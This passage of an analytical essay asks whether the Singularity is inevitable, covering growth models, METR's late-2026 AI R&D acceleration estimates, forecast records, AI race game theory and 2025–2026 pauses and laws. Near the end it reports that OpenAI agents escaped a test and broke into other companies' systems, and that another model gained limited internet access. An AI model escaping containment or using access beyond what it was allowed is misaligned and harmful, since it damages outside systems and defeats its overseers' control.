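Kurzweil's own model falls between the exponential and the hyperbolic. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He also assumes that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to the total computing power people buy, which is that power per dollar multiplied by their spending, N:

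dW/dt = c × N × W

With constant spending, W grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially at a rate g, starting from N₀, then

W(t) = W₀ × exp[(cN₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, which is eventually faster than any ordinary exponential but still finite on every date. The essay makes a mistake at this point. Its general formula has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which equals b^(cdt²), and an exponent that rises with the square of time does not give double exponential growth. The separate formula that Kurzweil fitted to his data does:

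calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023, roughly what he thinks a human brain performs, and about 10⁵⁸ in 2100. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. For the formula to hold, $1,000 would have to buy a computer that operates at Lloyd's limit and weighs more than 40,000 tonnes. Kurzweil wrote that his models did not approach the physical limits this century, but this formula does.

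The formula also failed much sooner. It predicted that computing power per dollar would double about once a year in the 2010s. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) studied 470 graphics processors (the type of chip most used to train AI) released between 2006 and 2021. They found a doubling time of about 2.5 years, longer than the two years Kurzweil reported for 1950 to 1966. Growth was still exponential, but the growth rate had stopped rising.

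### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Suppose that a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and can never exceed 1,000. A standard formula for such an S-curve is

x(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t))

| Years | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two curves differ by only 3 percent, so a small measurement error could hide the difference. The early numbers are also almost useless for estimating the ceiling. After five years, the S-curve stands at 31 with a ceiling of 1,000 and would stand at 32 with a ceiling of 10,000.

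Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, compiled the list of milestones that Kurzweil used and drew the opposite conclusion from it. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve. He thought the growth of complexity was already near the midpoint of its curve, so the pace of change would soon begin to fall.

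Modis and Kurzweil agree, rightly, that nothing physical grows exponentially forever. But early data can neither rule out a ceiling nor show where it is, as Modis himself discovered. In the mid-2000s he fitted an S-curve to internet use and forecast that it would level off near 72 percent. By 2023 about 95 percent of American adults were online, and by 2025 about three-quarters of the world's population was. Smartphones had made the internet cheaper and more useful, so the limit he had calculated from earlier users no longer applied. Kurzweil's law predicts this kind of replacement.

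A ceiling on machine intelligence would prevent the Singularity only if it were low enough. Machines that levelled off at a thousand times the human level would still be superintelligent. Walsh accepts that human intelligence is probably not close to any limit, but he sees little reason to think the limit is far above it.

### Whether improvements get harder to find

Hanson expects a slowdown because people usually find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones tend to be harder. This argument does not depend on fitting curves. Walsh quotes a related argument by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, which they called the "complexity brake". It holds that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. The feedback Kurzweil describes works in the opposite direction, because each improvement also supplies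 better tools for the next.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured which effect was stronger in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as follows:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip doubled steadily from the early 1970s to 2014. But by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in this field fell by about 7 percent a year. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

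In Kurzweil's equation, c corresponds to research productivity, and he treats it as a constant. Bloom and his colleagues found that it falls. Exponential growth continued because companies kept hiring more researchers, so Moore's law partly reflected their investment decisions. Those decisions could have gone differently, which counts against treating the trend as a law of nature.

The companies could not have multiplied their human researchers by 18 indefinitely, but they might be able to do so with AI. Economists often write the difficulty of finding new ideas as

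dA/dt = c × R × A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and its capacity grows in proportion to A, then

dA/dt = c × A^(2 − β)

Growth is then hyperbolic if β is less than 1, exponential if β equals 1, and slower than exponential if β is more than 1. Bloom and his colleagues estimated β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the US economy as a whole. These figures suggest that automating AI research could produce an explosion if the research resembles chip design, but would give only a temporary boost if it resembles the average industry.

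The equation also leaves out every input to research except researchers. AI laboratories need chips to run their experiments, and a million automated researchers would have to share those chips.

Walsh doubted in 2016 that being good at tasks would make a machine good at improving itself. He observed that human researchers' hard work, not better speech recognition, had improved deep learning. This was a fair description at the time, but by late 2026 AI systems were doing part of that work.

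### The pace of AI in late 2026

The strongest evidence that AI speeds up its own development comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR had access to confidential company information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

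If this is right, AI has begun to supply some of the R in the equation above. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The estimate strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group predicts when a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human ones. In August 2026, the member who expected the fastest progress gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

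The group's earlier forecasts show how unstable such dates are. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the forecasts barely moved in August. At that point, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that METR's estimate implied three months later. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their mistake, and progress was faster than they expected. But after such a large error in three months, the model's next forecast cannot be treated as certain.

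The November forecasts are also explicitly conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development substantially. The forecasters urge companies to slow it in this way, so they do not believe the Singularity is inevitable in the sense of being beyond human control.

**Pretraining loss.** A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this measure for the first time in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that tracking the loss is essential to understanding progress in AI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February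 2026, seven times as fast.

This is a striking change, but the loss captures only part of what a model can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mainly through training after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents a similar curve for Anthropic's models and also warns that the loss leaves out everything a model learns from later training.

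Broader measures of ability did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered the hypothesis in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, so a model that predicts text better does not always solve more problems.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers another explanation for the break in the loss data. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and one of its executives described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Accumulated human research, followed by several larger training runs, could then produce a sudden drop in loss without AI doing any of the research. If this explanation is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has caught up, whereas it should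 continue or speed up if AI is driving the improvement.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible growth curves, including an exponential and a hyperbolic one, to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. Three of the four measures of AI capability had clearly accelerated. Two straight lines described those three best, a steeper one for models trained to reason before they answer and another for all other models. Several other curves did almost as well, so the researchers could not determine the exact rate of growth. The three measures mostly covered mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers automatically.

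*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. If AI were accelerating its own development, the same company should speed up repeatedly. The record also fits both companies adopting the same training method at different times and each speeding up once. At the end of 2026 there were too few models to decide between these explanations, just as the first five years in the table above cannot reveal a ceiling.

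The growth trend may not hold for tasks that are hard to check. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In METR's original results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every four months. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations, they judged none of the evaluations useful. Choosing a good research question is part of AI research, so this weakness could slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

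Before these results, Altman said on a podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Experts quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, saying that AI cannot yet learn as it works or make itself smarter. METR's assessment weakens the second reason, since AI now does some of the work of building its successors. But doubling the pace of improvement is still far from the rupture in human history that Kurzweil calls the Singularity.

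The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, remained a sceptic in October and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is proverbially always 20 years away. The joke suits the history of AI forecasts better than it suits 2026, when AI was already doing valuable work and forecasters were moving their dates closer. His economic argument is stronger. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he asks whether demand for computation will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. Let p be the price of computation and ε the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1 percent. Then

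total spending is proportional to p^(1 − ε)

If the price falls by a factor of 1,000, spending doubles when ε is 1.1 and halves when ε is 0.9. Quiggin thinks the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, because computing has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. An elasticity slightly below 1 would leave investors with heavy losses and end the data centre boom. The investment that Kurzweil's third step relies on would then disappear, even if the technology still worked. In late November, Quiggin considered this outcome slightly more likely, but added that "no one can tell for sure".

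### Forecast dates and what happened

Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil all gave dates, so their records can be compared with events.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Moravec (1988): enough computing power for a human mind in a supercomputer by 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030 | Both came early, by his estimate of what the brain does |
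| Moravec (late 1990s): general-purpose household robots around 2010 and human-level robots around 2040 | The first came nowhere near on time, and the second is still open |
| Kurzweil (2001): one human brain's computing power for $1,000 around 2023 | Late |
| Kurzweil: AI that matches people at everything by 2029 | Three years left |
| Kurzweil: humans multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI by 2045 | Still open, but implants are far behind |

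The hardware forecasts differ because Kurzweil thought the brain performed about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's estimate. A $699 graphics card from 2017 exceeded Moravec's figure. The RTX 4090, a card from late 2022 that cost about $1,000 in 2001 prices, would have to be about 240 times faster to match Kurzweil's figure in ordinary arithmetic, and about 30 times faster in the less precise arithmetic that AI often uses. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the hardware Kurzweil forecast will arrive between 12 and 20 years late.

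Kurzweil's 2029 date has held up much better. It once seemed far too early, but by the end of 2026 the AI Futures Project expected something similar even sooner. He had also predicted that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature, which is a fair description of how companies came to train language models. But he thought the most compelling way to create intelligent software was to copy the brain's design, and he expected tiny robots to scan brains from the inside by 2030. If AI does match people by 2029, the date will have been right even though the hardware forecast was wrong and the main method was different. That would be evidence for his general optimism about computing, but much weaker evidence for the formula he used to calculate his dates.

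Sceptics also suspect that forecasters choose dates that suit them. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, asked colleagues when people would be able to upload their minds and noticed that the dates they gave fell around the end of their own expected lives. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "Maes-Garreau law" to people's tendency to predict a welcome technology for the latest date at which they could still be alive to enjoy it.

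Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge fit this pattern only partly. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 97 in 2045, older than most people live to be. But he also expects medicine to start outpacing ageing around 2030, when he will be 82, so by his own forecasts it would improve just in time for him to reach 2045. Moravec, born the same year, would be 91 in 2040. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been 86 at the end of his predicted range, but he feared the event too much for wishful thinking to explain his date.

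Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on a larger scale in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with the forecasters' ages and found no sign of the Maes-Garreau pattern. More than a third of the forecasters, regardless of age, put the event 15 to 25 years away. The more common temptation may be to pick a date soon enough to interest readers but so distant that few will hold the forecaster to it.

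### Vinge's futures without a Singularity

Vinge took seriously the possibility that he was wrong. In his 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, he still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he also described how history might go if it never came. In the first period of that history, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody works out how to write the software for real intelligence, and large projects collapse as he had described in 1993. By 2040 in this scenario, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity is.

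He then sketched three longer futures:

- In *A Return to MADness*, countries go back to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, known as mutual assured destruction or MAD, and a single bad afternoon destroys civilisation.
- In *The Golden Age*, the population shrinks peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and people live much longer. Over thousands of years, humanity can safely try out different ways of living.
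- In *The Wheel of Time*, disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and people rebuild it. Vinge found this much more plausible than the golden age.

The Age of Failed Dreams had become much less likely by 2026, but the nuclear scenario does not depend on software failing. A war could end the growth of computing next year, however steady that growth has been.

Vinge complained that humanity has only one history to learn from and cannot tell which risks would be fatal. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, partly so that a disaster in one place would not kill everyone. Over the centuries, dozens of separate societies could also compare their experience, as doctors learn what causes heart disease by following thousands of patients.

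## The argument that competition makes the Singularity inevitable

Computing power keeps growing only while people keep paying for it, and in principle they could all stop. In a few sentences of his 1993 paper, Vinge argued that rivalry would never let them:

1. Superhuman intelligence is possible.
2. Every advance in automation on the way to it gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
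3. The advantage is so attractive that somebody will pursue it, even if every government fears the result.
4. A law or custom against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first".
5. The Singularity will therefore happen if it can.

Vinge put an "if" in his conclusion because he was unsure of the first step. Competition makes people try harder, but it cannot help them build a machine that is impossible. For example, European princes competed for centuries to employ alchemists, who never managed to turn lead into gold.

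The fourth step is about who builds the machine, not when. If the leading country bans development and its nearest rival is five years behind, the ban delays the Singularity by about five years, or longer if the rival had been copying the leader's work.

The argument has a more serious gap at the last advance, the one that produces a superhuman machine. Vinge also argued that such a machine would be nobody's tool and that nobody could confine it. If so, whoever builds it gains no lasting advantage, and a competitor who understood this would want every advance except the last. Vinge answers that people may not recognise the last one. He imagined researchers who "were just tweaking some parameters" when their machine woke up. His argument therefore relies on ignorance as well as rivalry, and a reliable warning that a system was about to become uncontrollable would weaken it.

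Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche and argued that people still have some power over it because they set the initial conditions. Real avalanches allow more control than he suggested. Ski patrols use explosives to set off small ones while the slopes are empty, and engineers build fences that hold the snow in place. But patrols know which way the snow will slide, whereas Vinge admitted that the right nudge for the Singularity might not be clear.

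People who resist a technology can achieve three different things, and each would refute a different version of the inevitability claim:

- **Delay** means that the Singularity comes later than it otherwise would. A long enough delay would refute a forecast with a date, such as Kurzweil's 2045, but Vinge's conclusion has no date.
- **Shaping** means that people change how it comes, for example by solving safety problems beforehand. This would refute the claim that the outcome is out of human hands, which Vinge never made.
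- **Prevention** means that it never comes although it was possible. Only this would refute Vinge.

### The same reasoning in *The Coming Wave*

Vinge called the Singularity inevitable in 1983, before he argued from competition. Fisher and Severini note that he was then more certain of the event than of what would cause it. By 1993 he had three mechanisms: accelerating technology, the intelligence explosion, and people's desire for an advantage over competitors. Fisher and Severini call the last a "competition explosion" and add it to the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers described. The competition explosion matters most to the claim of inevitability, because the other two explosions stop if nobody pays for the research.

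Competition does not always make spending grow without limit. Suppose each extra dollar one company spends on AI leads its rival to spend another 50 cents, which leads the first company to spend another 25 cents, and so on. The total is two dollars. The total has no limit only if each company responds to an extra dollar with at least a dollar of its own. Even then, spending stops growing when investors can't or won't provide more money.

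Fisher and Severini find similar reasoning in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI. Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself. Elsewhere he attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. Fisher and Severini object that he avoids appealing to a cosmic destiny, as Kurzweil does, only by treating "technology" as a vast entity with its own fate.

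Governments can change incentives through taxes, liability laws and treaties, but they could do nothing about a law of technological growth. The ten steps towards containing AI at the end of Suleyman's book therefore make sense only if incentives are the cause.

### When stopping is in a country's interest

Vinge asserted that the prize outweighs the fear, but did not say how large either would have to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that can answer this, in which two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, losing to the rival is worth 0. If the winner loses control of the machine, both states suffer a harm of size C. A state that races and wins loses control 15 percent of the time, while one that pauses never does.

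If the two states are equally capable, each has an even chance of winning when both make the same choice. In one of the model's settings, a state that races while its rival pauses wins with probability 0.8176. Its expected result is then

0.8176 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.69 − 0.12C

The same method gives a state's expected result in all four cases.

| The state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
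| Pause | 0.50 | 0.18 − 0.12C |
| Race | 0.69 − 0.12C | 0.43 − 0.15C |

If C is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument fits this case. If C is between 1.6 and about 8.9, each state does best by copying the other, so both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. If C is above 8.9, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races.

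A leader who thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good should therefore stop even if rivals continue. But leaders act on the risk they perceive, and one who does not believe in the danger will race no matter how large C is. The 15 percent is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

They also conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence can be built encourages racing. With more uncertainty, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. However, one state always wins in their equations, so the model represents luck in the race, not doubt about whether superintelligence can be built.

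For the same reason, a pause in the model does not prevent superintelligence. Even when both states pause, one eventually builds it safely. The model makes a good case that self-interest can favour delay, but it does not address prevention. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

### Technologies that people held back

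Human reproductive cloning is the closest example of a technology that has been successfully prevented. Scientists announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys by the same method in 2018. Dozens of countries ban cloning people. The United States has no federal ban and there is no binding global treaty against it, yet nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human.

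Human cloning resembles AI in that small groups in many countries could attempt it. But a country that refuses to clone people loses nothing to one that does, because a cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up and is no more capable than the original. Vinge's second step therefore fails for cloning. Each better AI model, by contrast, can earn money within weeks.

Biological weapons are a better test of his argument because armies did want them. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a treaty that opened for signature in 1972 banned the weapons worldwide. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the programme only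 in 1992.

As Vinge's fourth step predicts, the country that obeyed the ban lacked weapons that its rival, the Soviet Union, built. But the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage, because germs spread slowly and unpredictably and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Most countries kept to the treaty partly because they gave up little by doing so.

A cheater would gain much more from AI than from biological weapons. But the biological weapons treaty has no inspection system, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a treaty with one would work. Inspectors for an AI treaty could look for the large data centres that train the most powerful models, which are harder to hide than a fermentation tank.

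Other cases show that restraint depends heavily on who would benefit from a technology. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that people gave up despite large incentives. One is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that forgoing these trials during the COVID-19 pandemic led to losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million deaths. Another is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which AI Impacts estimates would be worth a similar sum each year by the middle of the century.

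These sums are far larger than the stakes in most commercial decisions, but the benefits would have gone to the whole world. The ethics committees that declined to approve challenge trials would have received none of the money but much of the blame for any death. Vinge's argument is about advantages that an owner can keep, so these examples are weaker evidence against it than their size suggests.

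Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, discusses many more cases of restraint in an essay for Verfassungsblog, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries began or considered. He argues that people underestimate restraint because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. This is a fair point, but the lack of traces also makes it hard to tell whether a government decided against a technology or never wanted it. Maas also warns against drawing too much hope about AI from this record. Restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it earned anything, or when one institution controlled it, and neither is true of AI.

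The longest delay was in Japan. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described it to 80,000 Hours in 2025. The Tokugawa regime, which began in the early 1600s, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how far firearms disappeared, since farmers kept many to protect their crops, but Japan fell far behind Western military technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

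Japan delayed firearms for some 200 years, far longer than anyone now proposes to delay AI, and then gave in, as Vinge would expect. The sea had protected Japan from rivals. Today's AI companies have no such protection, and a company that stopped for even two years might lose all its customers.

### The charge of technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) accuses both AI optimists and AI pessimists of technological determinism, because both usually presume that human-level AI is coming whatever people want. He favours social constructivism, the view that people make every technology for their own purposes. In his view, talk of an inevitable Singularity hides the purposes of the corporations and billionaires who pay for AI and hope to escape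 death.

The charge fits Kurzweil, who calls the Singularity a destiny, better than Vinge. Vinge feared the Singularity and traced it to human competitiveness as well as to what technology makes possible. Also, the fact that people have purposes does not prove that they are free to abandon them. A company that builds AI for profit may go bankrupt if it stops.

Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on this dispute and noticed that the answer depends on the scale of the study. Historians who examine particular decisions see people with ideas and interests, and tend to become constructivists. Those who compare centuries see patterns that no individual chose. He compares them to scientists who study waves. Some find that wind makes ripples, and others find that thrown rocks do. Both groups laugh at a colleague who says that the Moon raises the water level, but all three are right, and of the three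 causes only the Moon explains the tides.

Constructivists could fairly ask what mechanism produces the apparent pattern in history, since without one the pattern may be an illusion. Dafoe answers that technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group may ignore a useful invention for a while, but a rival that adopts it will eventually take that group's resources or force it to adopt the invention too.

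This gives Vinge's argument a mechanism without assuming that technology has a will, but the argument still leaves much undecided. Rivalry rewards inventions that serve their owners, so it pushes people towards useful AI much more clearly than towards a machine that escapes its owner. The pressure can also take centuries to arrive, as Japan's history shows.

### Whether belief in a race can start one

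Fisher and Severini suspect that the claim of inevitability is partly self-fulfilling. Anyone who believes that superintelligence is certain to arrive has a strong reason to get it first. If it does become inevitable, they write, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

The model by Roussel and colleagues can show when this would happen. Let p be the probability that the rival will race. Pausing is the better choice if

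(1 − p) × 0.50 + p × (0.18 − 0.12C) > (1 − p) × (0.69 − 0.12C) + p × (0.43 − 0.15C)

If C is 3, this holds only while p is below about 52 percent. A government that thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to race should pause. If a speech or newspaper article predicting a race raises that estimate to 60 percent, it should race. If the rival hears the same prediction and reasons the same way, both will race and the prediction will come true. When C is below 1.6, however, racing is better whatever the government believes about its rival.

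Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that the United States and China could talk themselves into a race. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues respond that China's public statements and behaviour do not clearly suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence before the United States. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. Much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government fears one.

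*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that the US–China race is largely a fiction and that the actual race is mainly between American companies. This weakens the case for a national race but not Vinge's argument, which applies equally well to companies. It also makes a solution look easier, because one government could regulate most of the competitors.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence is also a case against it. Advocates of a race say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that believes it is about to lose has an equally strong reason to sabotage the project or go to war. A race would also leave less time to make the machine controllable.

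The usual reply to all these critics is that rivalry exists whether or not anyone believes in the Singularity. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that over two centuries, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. Companies likewise want better products than their competitors', even if they know nothing about the Singularity. In 2025 Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, which is evidence that Americans are not the only ones competing.

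The reply explains well why AI keeps improving, but it is less convincing about the final step to superintelligence. Milner and Solstad measured how fast countries took up railways, telephones and other inventions that already worked, not whether countries would build something they expected to destroy them. The more dangerous a technology is to its owner, the more the decision to build it depends on what each side believes about the other.

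### Promises, pauses and laws in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, and the Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures. In the institute's polling, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made Vinge's argument against bans, saying that a ban in one country would give China an enormous advantage. The proposed ban was not limited to one country, though the signatories had not explained how to get every country to adopt it.

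Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence for Vinge's argument in these two years. The company had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Four months later, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026), the company said a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing". It wanted everyone to slow down but was unwilling to slow down alone, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

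On 28 July, staff of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signatures and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories describe every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace. They thus accept Vinge's account of what happens to anyone who stops alone, but reject his assumption that nobody can arrange for everyone to stop together.

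In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies not to wait for the federal government to act. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinating the pace of development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But competition law limits what rivals may agree to, so the companies might need a government's help even to slow down voluntarily.

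OpenAI did stop alone, but only briefly. In July, its agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company announced a two-week pause of some training in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after another model gained limited access to the internet. By the time OpenAI described that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), training had resumed with tighter controls.

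A simple calculation shows what such a pause costs. At the pace METR measured, one doubling of task length every four months (122 days), a company that stands still for d days while its rivals continue falls behind by a factor of

2^(d/122)

In 11 days, OpenAI's rivals gained about 6 percent. The pauses show that a company in a race can stop for days to fix a known fault without falling far behind, but they are poor evidence that it could stop for a year, which would put it behind by a factor of eight.

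Dario Amodei has proposed solving this problem by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined rules that would require all the leading American laboratories to assess risks, admit outside testers and perhaps wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The government could also block dangerous training. If the wait stopped progress completely, a company that observed it alone would fall behind by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, which is why Amodei wants it to apply to everyone. He opposes a general pause. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had backed his earlier call for a slowdown, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

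Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since rules that only rich companies can afford to follow keep out smaller ones. But his suspicion doesn't fit Vinge's picture of competitors who resist every restraint. If leading companies can profit from slowing down, they may sometimes support regulation out of self-interest.

A bill for full prevention has made less progress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It had not become law by early December. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That the bill did not pass within three months is weak evidence for Vinge, because most bills in Congress never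 pass. Its passage would not refute him either, because he expected that some countries might ban the technology and that others would then get it first.

### How long a ban would have to last

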